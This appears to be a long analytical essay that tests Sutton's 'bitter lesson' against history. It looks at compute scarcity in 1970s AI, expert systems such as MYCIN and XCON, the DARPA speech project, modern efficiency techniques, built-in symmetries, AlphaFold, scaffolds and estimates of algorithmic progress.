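A large AI laboratory of the mid-1970s typically ran on a PDP-10, a computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, puts its speed at about a million instructions a second and its memory at 9.4 million bits (roughly 1.2 megabytes). It drew 10 kilowatts of electricity. Several people used it at once, so each had about a tenth of its computing power. Programs run through an interpreter for Lisp, the usual language of AI research, were 10 to 100 times slower than carefully written machine code.

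The table uses figures from Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, for the computers that AI researchers could afford.

| Period | Typical price | Million instructions per second for one program |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | about 1 |
| 1970s | $1 million | about 1 |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | about 1 |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | about 1 |
| 1997 | a few thousand dollars | over 100 |

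The price of the same computing power fell about a thousandfold in a little over twenty years, or about 1.35-fold a year before adjusting for inflation. But the money available for each machine fell just as fast, so the computing power available to each program barely grew. Moravec calls this lack of growth "the long stall".

The period therefore helps to separate two readings of Sutton's argument. If falling prices were enough, general methods should have been gaining ground from 1960 to 1990. The record fits better with the reading that the amount of compute matters, and that built-in knowledge holds its own until programs get more of it. Chess was the main visible exception to the flat trend in compute available to programs, because its prestige attracted computer companies and designers of special machines, and in chess heavy search pulled ahead. The figures are rough, though, and chess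 is only one, unusually clear-cut task.

### How a rule-based system works

MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s, recommended drugs for serious infections. One of its best-known rules says, in plain English:

IF the organism is Gram-negative (it does not hold a certain purple stain), AND it is rod-shaped, AND it grows without oxygen, THEN there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.

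The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a specialist's judgement of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Certainty factors run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. Suppose the laboratory is sure about the stain and the oxygen, but only 0.8 sure about the shape. The rule then supports *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, the two combine as

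0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.69.

The second rule closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty, so further evidence always helps but the total never passes 1.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify it and checked their conditions. If the available data didn't show whether a condition held, it looked for other rules that could determine this or prompted the doctor for the answer.

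MYCIN didn't need much computing. It had about 500 rules, and even if checking one took 10,000 instructions, a PDP-10 could check them all in about five seconds, or fifty if it was busy with other users. The doctor probably spent longer typing. Programs like this were practical on 1970s machines because specialists had already done most of the learning from cases.

### MYCIN against the specialists

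In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a hospital resident and a medical student each read the same written summaries and chose a treatment. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. Eight outside experts then rated all the prescriptions, including MYCIN's and the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that one prescriber was a program.

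The experts found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with 55.5% on average for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. Neither MYCIN nor the patients' own doctors ever failed to cover a treatable infection, but the doctors tended to prescribe more drugs than necessary.

The result was impressive, and the blind rating makes it more convincing than most evaluations of the time. It doesn't prove that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, who scored 62.5%, because they differed by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation. The test also didn't cover examining a patient or deciding what belongs in the summary.

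MYCIN's knowledge came from specialists' experience, published case series and hundreds of hospital records. A few hundred records can help a specialist refine a rule, but they are very little data for a program learning about meningitis from scratch.

### XCON and the cost of keeping rules up to date

XCON, originally called R1, was the great commercial success. It took a customer's order for one of DEC's VAX computers and worked out which parts were needed and how they fitted together. A typical computer had about 90 components, and many rules governed which could go together. DEC had already tried to write a conventional program for the job and failed.

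Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, and was thought to save DEC $25 million a year. DEC itself claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. DEC had reason to estimate generously, but even the lower figure is large.

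XCON started with 480 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reported 6,200, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly 12 every working day. The program still performed well but was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. If each cost $100,000 a year, together they cost about $6 million a year, well below even the lower estimate of the savings. Upkeep was a serious burden, but XCON probably still saved DEC more than it cost. A company with fewer orders would have needed much of the same upkeep and saved less.

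XCON is weak evidence that scarce compute favours built-in knowledge, because its task suited rules for another reason. DEC's engineers had designed the computers and could state which parts fitted together. A learning program would have had to infer this from past orders, many of them out of date, and more compute would not have corrected them. About half the rules changed each year, so if the changes were random, only a quarter of the rules would be the same after two years.

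### Feigenbaum's case for knowledge and Moravec's for power

Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford research that produced MYCIN, concluded from such programs that a program's power comes mainly from what it knows about its field. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the slogan of the time as "in the knowledge lies the power". Early AI researchers had hoped for one reasoning method that would work in any field, but their programs ran out of time and memory on realistic problems. According to Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum held that a program with a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match a highly capable professional.

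His claim could be true because knowledge is essential to intelligence however fast computers are, or only because knowledge saves a program from searching through possibilities that a faster machine could check. MYCIN's success is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether written rules would keep their advantage on a faster machine.

Moravec argued in 1976 that the shortage of computing was "distorting our work". He thought researchers were wasting years on clever shortcuts that might not exist, when brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. He estimated that human vision performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a million-pixel image. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times slower than human vision. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons in the brain and how fast they fire, also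 gave a shortfall of about a factor of a million.

The files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, contain a reply from the same month. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) calls the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false". It points out that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, someone could demonstrate it on one picture by running the program for that long.

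This is a strong objection to the idea that researchers already had the right programs and lacked only speed. It is weaker against learning, because a learning program has to process many images before it performs well. At two days each, a million images would take about 5,000 years. Researchers with a slow machine can wait for it to test a finished program, but waiting is not a solution when the program needs a huge number of examples or when they have to try hundreds of versions to find one that works.

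Moravec's timetable was far too optimistic. He expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy computing equal to a human brain by 1986. By the prices in his 1998 account, a million dollars in the late 1980s bought about 100 workstations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the computing he had forecast. He had also raised his estimate of the brain's power about a hundredfold by then. His explanation of AI's slow progress has held up better. He wrote in 1998 that machines were suddenly reading text and recognising speech, a few years after the computing available to each program had begun to rise.

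### The speech project of 1971 to 1976

The American military research agency DARPA paid several laboratories to build programs that could understand connected speech. The programs were supposed to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy recalls that the specification let a program take a few times as long as the speech itself, on a machine doing 100 million instructions a second, about a hundred times faster than a PDP-10. The planners were therefore designing for a much faster computer than was typical in 1971.

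*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, gives the results for the four final systems. The branching factor in the table is the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point in a sentence, so a higher number means a harder task.

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
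| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 | 33 or 46 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |

Only Harpy and Hearsay-II, both from Carnegie Mellon University, were given the same test, so the other two systems may look worse than they were. Hearsay-II was tested on only 22 sentences from one speaker, so its 9% error rate amounts to two mistakes.

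Hearsay-II recognised speech using separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and grammar. The programs wrote hypotheses to a shared "blackboard", and a scheduler selected which to pursue next. If one program produced a likely phrase, another could use the grammar to predict the neighbouring words and a third could compare those words with the recording.

Harpy did most of this work in advance. Its developers wrote a grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word and rules for how sounds change where words meet. Another program took 13 hours on a PDP-10 to combine these into one network of 15,000 points. Every route through the network was a permitted sentence with a permitted pronunciation. To recognise speech, Harpy went through the recording one segment at a time and kept only the routes that scored close to the best so far. It usually checked only about 3% of the network.

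On a machine running a million instructions a second, Harpy would take about 73 seconds to process an average test sentence of 2.6 seconds, and Hearsay-II would take nearly four minutes. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, thought Harpy won partly because its efficiency let it keep more alternatives open, so it was less likely to discard the right one early. Harpy also had better rules for the joins between words, and its developers had debugged it more thoroughly, which was easier because each test took less computing time. When computing was scarce, efficiency therefore helped both a program's performance and its development.

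Built-in knowledge saved compute in these systems. In one experiment with Hearsay-II, loosening the grammar while keeping the same 250 words raised the error rate from 5.9% to 20.6% and made processing take 2.7 times as long. Reddy called the project one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge had made a program faster as well as more accurate. The drawback was that the system could not understand a speaker who went outside the grammar.

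### Where Sutton's account simplifies

According to Sutton, newer statistical methods won the speech recognition competition against special methods that relied heavily on human knowledge. The statistical methods did much more computation and were based on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the audible result of a hidden sequence of states, with a probability for each step from one state to the next.

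The winner, Harpy, doesn't fit this description well. It used less computation than any other finalist, and people had written most of its knowledge by hand. According to Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy combined features of two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon, but left out Dragon's transition probabilities. It did learn some things from data, adjusting its sound templates to each speaker using about 20 training sentences.

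Dragon fits Sutton's account much better. James Baker built it around a Markov model, and it searched every possible route to find the best one. In Reddy's figures, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran 5 to 10 times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's unified network but dropped the exhaustive search to save computing. Harpy's simple search over one network beat a more elaborate organisation of expert knowledge, as Sutton would expect, but it relied on handwritten knowledge and worked within a tight limit on compute.

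Statistical speech recognition rose later and largely outside the project. At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's group estimated probabilities from recordings and text instead of asking linguists for rules. For example, if "show" followed 30 of the 100 appearances of "please", the program would give "show" a probability of about 0.3 after "please". KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* dates an influential IBM paper on this approach to 1983, seven years after Harpy's success, and the remark by IBM's Robert Mercer that "There is no data like more data" to 1985.

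Sutton is right about the direction the field took, but 1976 is a poor example of statistical methods winning. That year's contest seems to have come before computing was cheap enough for general methods to beat expert knowledge, and the best program combined expert knowledge with search. Harpy's approach also needed cheaper computing to go further, because its network grew quickly as the language became more complex. Erman and colleagues noted that falling memory and processing costs would make larger networks practical. If computing had stopped getting cheaper, Harpy's developers would have had to rely on techniques like the one in Locust, a version that kept the network on disk and loaded pieces as needed. On a small computer, Locust was about as fast and accurate as Harpy on a PDP-10.

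### Why expert systems declined

Companies were investing around $1 billion a year in expert systems by 1985, according to Senator, and by the early 1990s the industry had collapsed. Getting knowledge out of specialists was a large part of the problem. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed them, drafted rules, tested the rules on cases and went back to the specialists with the mistakes. Several firms sold "shells", general programs that could apply rules but came without any, and the rules were the expensive part. According to Communications of the ACM, companies bought the software to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain it, at a time when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up their pay.

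The systems were also brittle. MYCIN's rules covered infections, and a patient with some other illness could still get a confident but useless answer. Expert systems had no common sense and didn't learn from their mistakes. Even a system that worked well might be worth little because, as Senator points out, diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job.

The Cyc project tried to reduce brittleness by writing down common-sense knowledge. Its leader, Doug Lenat, estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to enter enough knowledge for the program to learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but the original plan failed, partly because so much knowledge proved impossible to keep consistent. Computers improved enormously during those decades, so a shortage of compute does not obviously explain the failure.

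Cheap computing did destroy one part of the industry, the market for Lisp machines. These were expensive workstations, sold by companies such as Symbolics, with processors designed to run Lisp quickly. Ordinary workstations from Sun and Apollo had far more customers and soon did the same work for much less money. If a specialised machine is three times as fast for its price, and ordinary machines improve 1.4-fold a year while it doesn't improve, its lead lasts a little over three years. If progress in computing stalled, the specialised machine could keep its lead much longer, although larger sales could still make ordinary machines cheaper.

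But the end of Lisp machines didn't have to end expert systems, which could run on the new workstations and later on personal computers. Falling hardware prices should have helped them. The cost of interviewing experts and maintaining the systems was mostly wages, and brittleness came from missing knowledge, so these problems would have existed even if chips had never improved.

The expert systems industry collapsed around 1990, more than twenty years before deep learning became dominant, so learning systems did not drive it out of the market. This supports Sutton's premise that the gains from built-in knowledge level off. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983, also supports it. According to Communications of the ACM, the programme assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Speech recognition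 progressed well, but other projects disappointed, and at the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship attempt to build a self-driving vehicle.

### Was compute really what held learning back?

Expert systems may have looked good mainly because learning methods had so little data. There was no web to supply text and photographs, and most of what doctors and engineers knew was on paper or in their heads. Even with a thousand PDP-10s, a laboratory would still have had only a few hundred meningitis records.

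Learning algorithms were also immature. Backpropagation, the method that now trains almost all neural networks, became widely known only in 1986, and many researchers had stopped looking for such a method. In her 1983 textbook, quoted in Communications of the ACM, Elaine Rich dismissed in two sentences programs that learn from random networks, because none had met with "any degree of success".

LeCun's 1989 digit recogniser gives a rough idea of how much these other shortages mattered. It trained for three days on a Sun workstation. If the Sun was about ten times as fast as a PDP-10, the same training would have taken about a month on a PDP-10 with no other users. A laboratory in 1976 could therefore probably have trained this network if it had known the method and had the 7,291 labelled images.

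It would have been much harder to invent the network on that machine, because each failed attempt would also have taken a month. Compute, data and algorithms therefore partly overlap as explanations. Scarce computing slowed the search for better algorithms, and while the algorithms were poor there was little reason to pay people to collect and label data. We can't say how much of the delay each one caused, but the history doesn't support blaming it all on slow machines.

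Fashion and politics also made expert systems look stronger than they were. In the early 1980s Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project, and Feigenbaum campaigned successfully for American spending in response. Some of the boom came from fear of falling behind rather than from results. MYCIN's ratings and XCON's orders are better evidence of how well the systems worked than the number of companies founded, but both came from narrow tasks with good specialists to consult.

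### How a future stall would differ

The 1970s and 1980s give moderate support to the claim that a low level of compute favours built-in knowledge. The speech project is the best evidence, because its developers measured how knowledge reduced both errors and processing time. The period is much weaker evidence about a stall in computing, because developers would now start with far more compute. Nesov's estimate for the largest AI training system of 2026 is about 10²¹ operations a second, roughly a million billion times the speed of a PDP-10. Developers would also start with the effective learning algorithms, enormous datasets and trained models that their predecessors lacked.

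A new MYCIN would have to compete with those models. The original had no such rival, and a doctor without a specialist nearby had only a textbook as an alternative. The new system might still do better where rules are exact, where they change too quickly for old data to be useful, or where a device has too little power to run a large model. But it would still carry the original's wage costs, which a stall in chip prices would not reduce.

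## Making general learners cheaper and building in expert knowledge

Developers who couldn't get more compute could try to use less. Efficiency engineering reduces the compute a general learner needs for training and use, without adding knowledge about a particular task. In knowledge engineering, people build in what they know about the task so that the system has less to learn. Sutton's lesson would be in doubt only if knowledge engineering worked better.

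Harpy, the 1976 speech recognition program, saved computation by dropping unpromising routes early, which works in almost any search over sequences. It also had expert knowledge built in as a handwritten grammar, but this was useful only for the sentences it covered.

### A test with two parts

In less obvious cases, it helps to ask whether the change carries over to other tasks and whether it keeps helping as compute grows. A faster way to multiply numbers does both. A rule about where to put a rook does not carry over to other tasks, and it also stops helping if a larger network would have learned it anyway.

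As compute grows, the advantage from a change to a general method can stay constant, grow or shrink. In the crossover example, the general method's error is C^(−0.1), where C is compute. A change that always lowers the error by 20% is equivalent to multiplying compute by (1 ÷ 0.8)^10, or about 9, at any budget. A change that raises the exponent from 0.10 to 0.12 is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 6 when C is 10,000 and by about 40 when C is 100 million. A change that helps at small budgets but lowers the exponent loses its advantage as compute grows and eventually increases the error.

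### How four efficiency methods work

Lower-precision arithmetic represents numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each small group of numbers its own scale. The positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the largest number in a group is 0.12, the scale is 0.02, and 0.05 becomes 2.5, which the chip must round to 2 or 3. These stand for 0.04 and 0.06. Choosing between them at random keeps the average at 0.05, so the rounding errors don't consistently bias training in one direction. A model with 8 billion parameters shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4.5, including the scales.

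Training with shorter numbers works for nearly any neural network, and it seems to hold up fairly well at scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format closely tracked an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training. Switching to 16 bits near the end reduced the gap. But *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which tested models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, found that some layers have to stay in higher precision, so the saving is smaller than the change in number length suggests.

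A mixture-of-experts layer splits part of the network into many experts, which are blocks of learned parameters and contain no human expertise, and uses only a few for each token. If a model has 64 billion parameters in 64 experts and uses two experts per token, it uses 2 billion parameters, or 3.1%. That takes about 4 billion operations per token instead of 128 billion. The model isn't as good as one that uses all 64 billion every time, so it should be compared with an ordinary model of equal quality. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that an ordinary model would need over seven times the compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²² operations and 3.1% of its parameters active.

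The same work finds that the advantage grows with compute. However, the sevenfold figure is an extrapolation, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent. The method also reduces arithmetic but not memory, because all 64 billion parameters must be stored, so it is a poor choice if memory is what stops getting cheaper.

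Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Ordinary text shows only which word came next, whereas the teacher gives a probability for every possible word, so the student learns more from each example. The formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the full cost as

compute = 3 × Fₛ × Dₛ + Fₜ × Dₛ + 3 × Fₜ × Dₜ,

where F is the number of operations needed to process one token, D is the number of training tokens, and s and t stand for student and teacher. Suppose the student has 1 billion parameters and trains on 100 billion tokens, while the teacher has 10 billion and trained on a trillion. At two operations per parameter, the three terms are 6 × 10²⁰, 2 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²². The student's own training is about 1% of the total. If the teacher already exists, the remaining cost pays for itself after the student has processed about 144 billion tokens for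 users.

Distillation works for many tasks, but as with Alpaca, someone has to train the larger model first.

The fourth method speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others. For 8,000 tokens, the comparisons fill a table of 64 million numbers, or 128 megabytes at 16 bits each, and the standard method writes this table to the chip's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works on blocks small enough for the fast memory on the processor and never stores the whole table. For long texts, ignoring constants, it cuts memory traffic by a factor of

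M ÷ d²,

where M is how many numbers the fast memory holds and d is the length of the lists of numbers that it compares. With M at 50,000 and d at 64, that is about 12. *FlashAttention* (2022) measured a drop from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes on a version of GPT-2, about ninefold. The program ran much faster even though it did more arithmetic, because it recalculated some results instead of fetching them.

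The answers are the same as before, so results don't get worse on any task that uses attention. But the arithmetic still quadruples when the text doubles in length. *FlashAttention* also includes a proof that no exact method can do fundamentally better on memory traffic for every size of fast memory. Programs like this also depend on the chip. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits a later version, which uses features of the H100, with a further speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times. If chips stopped changing, engineers would have more time to tune programs to them, and the tuning would stay useful for longer.

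### Convolution and other built-in symmetries

Convolution is harder to classify because it reduces the number of weights by assuming that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights, which the network reuses at every position. A layer that connected every pixel of a 224 by 224 image to every pixel of another the same size would need about 2.5 billion weights.

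Sutton's essay is not much help in distinguishing general methods from built-in expert knowledge. He allows for convolution but also names space and symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, even though convolution builds in assumptions about both.

It carries over well from one kind of image to another, but less well to language. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten types of network at several sizes. The table compares the plain transformer with one that uses lightweight convolutions. Operation counts are for a single pass, in the same units throughout.

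| Size | Transformer: operations | Transformer: loss | Convolution: operations | Convolution: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.2 | 2.47 | 1.2 | 2.50 |
| Small | 3.7 | 2.02 | 3.8 | 2.10 |
| Base | 11.4 | 1.75 | 10.6 | 1.95 |
| Large | 34.3 | 1.61 | 41.0 | 1.76 |
| XL | 63.8 | 1.49 | 77.0 | 1.75 |

The transformer and the convolutional model perform almost equally well at the smallest size. In the last step, compute nearly doubles for both, but the transformer's loss falls by 0.12 and the convolutional model's by only 0.01. A laboratory that tested only tiny models could easily have thought convolution was a reasonable choice for language. The success of transformers such as ViT-5 suggests that something similar happens in vision.

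Exact symmetries, like those in lattice field theory, may be different. A network is equivariant if, for example, rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how colliding rigid objects would move, using budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The equivariant transformer outperformed an ordinary one by a similar factor at every budget. When trained on rotated copies of the data, the ordinary transformer could learn from as little data as the equivariant one.

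In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that networks for predicting the forces between atoms had better scaling exponents when they had more symmetry built in, so their lead widened with compute. They measured compute in GPU hours as well as operations, which matters because equivariant networks (those with built-in symmetry) often use GPUs inefficiently.

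This is the best evidence against the idea that built-in knowledge always stops helping. But it comes from models that fit on one 40-gigabyte GPU, and the trend might not continue in much larger ones. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a network that learns the symmetry from data and runs faster as a result. Its accuracy improved as it learned the symmetry more exactly, so the symmetry clearly matters, but people may not have to build it in.

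### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes several pieces of knowledge built into the network. The network compares the protein with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together in evolution are probably physically close. It also keeps a table of every pair of amino acids and updates it by considering three amino acids at a time, since the distances between them must be consistent. For example, if A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C. One part of the network gives the same result however the protein is turned.

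In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with a typical backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Biologists had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins, so a general learner would have had little data to learn from.

Its successor kept only some of this knowledge. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, removed the special treatment of rotations and most of the processing of related proteins, but kept the table of pairs. The simpler design also handles DNA, RNA and drug molecules. It still does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and on ten RNA structures it didn't match the best entry that had help from human experts.

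Apple's SimpleFold goes further and uses only general transformer blocks. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, score it on a common measure of similarity to the true shape, where 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.837 on an easier test, compared with 0.863 for AlphaFold 2, and scored 0.720 on a harder test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 0.845. Making SimpleFold 30 times larger raised its score on the harder test from 0.611 to 0.720, though the largest version also had more training data.

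SimpleFold isn't really an example of learning without expert knowledge, because the knowledge its designers left out of the network still entered through its training data. It trained on about 9 million structures, nearly all of them predictions by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2.

Meanwhile, ByteDance has successfully scaled up the built-in part. *SeedFold* (2025) reports that widening the table of pairs helped more than adding layers, though with diminishing returns. ByteDance also made the triangle updates, a piece of built-in expert knowledge, more efficient, so that doubling a protein's length multiplies their computation by about four instead of eight. SeedFold beat AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks in ByteDance's own tests.

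The test therefore gives different results for two parts of AlphaFold, neither of which would help with a task like translating French. The rotation machinery turned out to be unnecessary once the network changed, but the table of pairs also works for other molecules and still helps in larger models.

### Tools and workflows around language models

A language model that fixes software bugs usually runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, instructions and a sequence of steps. Dettmers's corrections for misspelled function names were one example. Scaffolds look like knowledge engineering because people write them partly from their knowledge of how programmers work.

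Scaffolds seem to help less as models improve. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6 to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. With the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, they ranged from 73.2 to 77.6%, and a scaffold of about 100 lines came within a percentage point of the best score. The comparison is slightly unfair because it includes fewer scaffolds for the newer models. But *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) also predicts that complex scaffolds will help less as models improve, and the researchers chose to train the model instead.

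The scaffold can matter a lot even when the model is fixed. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds for GPT-4o on 300 bugs. The best scaffold solved 147, but 184 were solved by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five. A laboratory that couldn't afford a better model would have good reason to work on its scaffold.

Some parts of a scaffold are more general than others. A tool for searching files is useful in almost any project, so it is closer to efficiency engineering than a list of steps for fixing one kind of bug is. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which tools raised the score by 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory raised it by 5.6, while the written instructions on their own lowered it by 2.3. The whole scaffold carried over to four families of models, but *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) warns that a workflow that helps one model may not help another,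 or may harm it.

Scaffolds can also substitute for compute. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini beat the full GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four tests. A human-designed scaffold still had an advantage where the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed steps. It's unclear whether a small model could learn to do without the scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) investigates this on bracket-matching and a puzzle game, by training a model of the same size to imitate the model and scaffold together.

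### Small models trained for one job

Fine-tuning means training a finished general model further on examples of one job. The procedure works for insurance claims as well as for software, so it passes the first part of the test, but each model it produces is good mainly at its own job. Expert knowledge enters through the choice of examples. Fine-tuning counts as efficiency if one judges the procedure and as knowledge engineering if one judges the product, and the test doesn't specify which to judge.

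The second part is no clearer. A larger general model may eventually do the job without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning might improve the larger model too.

There is some evidence that small specialised models can do well. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on using language models for structured data such as tables, molecules and time series. In one experiment, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The stripped-down systems performed as well or better, and trained and ran up to 1,000 times faster. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has moved to other parts of these systems rather than disappeared.

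One person chose the papers, so the selection may be uneven. The review also focuses on language models, which are not the only general learners. It describes TabPFN, a non-language network that was trained on a huge range of artificial tables and also works for forecasting. A specialised model that beats a language model at forecasting can therefore still lose to a different general learner.

### Why a stall should favour efficiency engineering

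The main argument is that an improvement to a general model saves money on every task the model does. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year running one general model on 1,000 tasks, an average of $1 million on each. Engineers who make the model 20% cheaper to run save $200 million a year. Handwritten rules that completely replace the model on an average task save at most $1 million a year, before the cost of writing them. To save as much as the engineers, the company would have to replace the model on more than 200 tasks and pay for specialists in each one, as well as the kind of upkeep that made XCON expensive.

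The efficiency engineers don't need to know anything about the 1,000 tasks, and their work also applies to the next task. This makes the argument convincing for companies that use one model for many purposes, as the large AI developers do.

The case against building in expert rules is weaker if a few tasks account for most of the computing. Suppose rules for one task cost $2 million to write and $600,000 a year to maintain, or $5 million over five years, and save a tenth of a cent per query. If the price of computing stays the same, the rules pay for themselves at a billion queries a year. If computing gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, the saving per query shrinks and the rules need about 1.75 billion. Rules are therefore worthwhile for more tasks if computing stops getting cheaper. A spam filter or a check on card payments might well handle enough queries. But efficiency engineering weakens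 the case for rules, because a cheaper general model leaves less for them to save.

AlphaFold shows that the cost of expert knowledge can be spread over many uses, even on a narrow task. Wang and colleagues note that public databases now hold hundreds of millions of predicted protein structures. If AlphaFold's built-in knowledge cost $100 million, which is probably far too high an estimate, that would be less than a dollar per structure.

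Safety can justify building in expert knowledge at much lower volumes of use. If a system makes a $10 million mistake once in every million uses, mistakes cost an average of $10 per use, which is usually far more than the computing. A written limit on the dose a medical pump can deliver is worth having even if it prevents only some mistakes, and an inspector can check it. *Harness Engineering* notes that businesses need safety measures that benchmarks don't capture. But a hospital would want the limit even if computing were free, so a stall in computing prices would hardly change the case for it.

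Writing rules may also get cheaper. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, general models wrote the task-specific steps that people used to write. If they become good at this, a stall could lead to many more specialised systems without people having to interview experts again. Sutton wrote that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us", so rules that a general learner had found would fit his view.

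## How far efficiency gains could replace better chips

Researchers already make general learning methods more efficient every year, so efficiency gains would replace better chips only if they came faster than before. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, a fixed budget buys 4.2 times as much effective compute each year. If computing stopped getting cheaper, algorithms would have to become 4.2 times as efficient each year to keep up that pace. They might instead improve more slowly, because much of the progress credited to algorithms may depend on having more compute.

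### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The usual measure of efficiency gains is how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. If a 2025 model needs a quarter of the training compute to match a 2024 model, algorithmic efficiency has improved fourfold in a year.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

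A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. They combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single capability scale and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of its training methods and data. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, then measured how fast b rose among the leading models. On average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

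The result depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Family of models | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

If compute seems to help less, more of the improvement is attributed to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate would be four- to fivefold, close to the older one.

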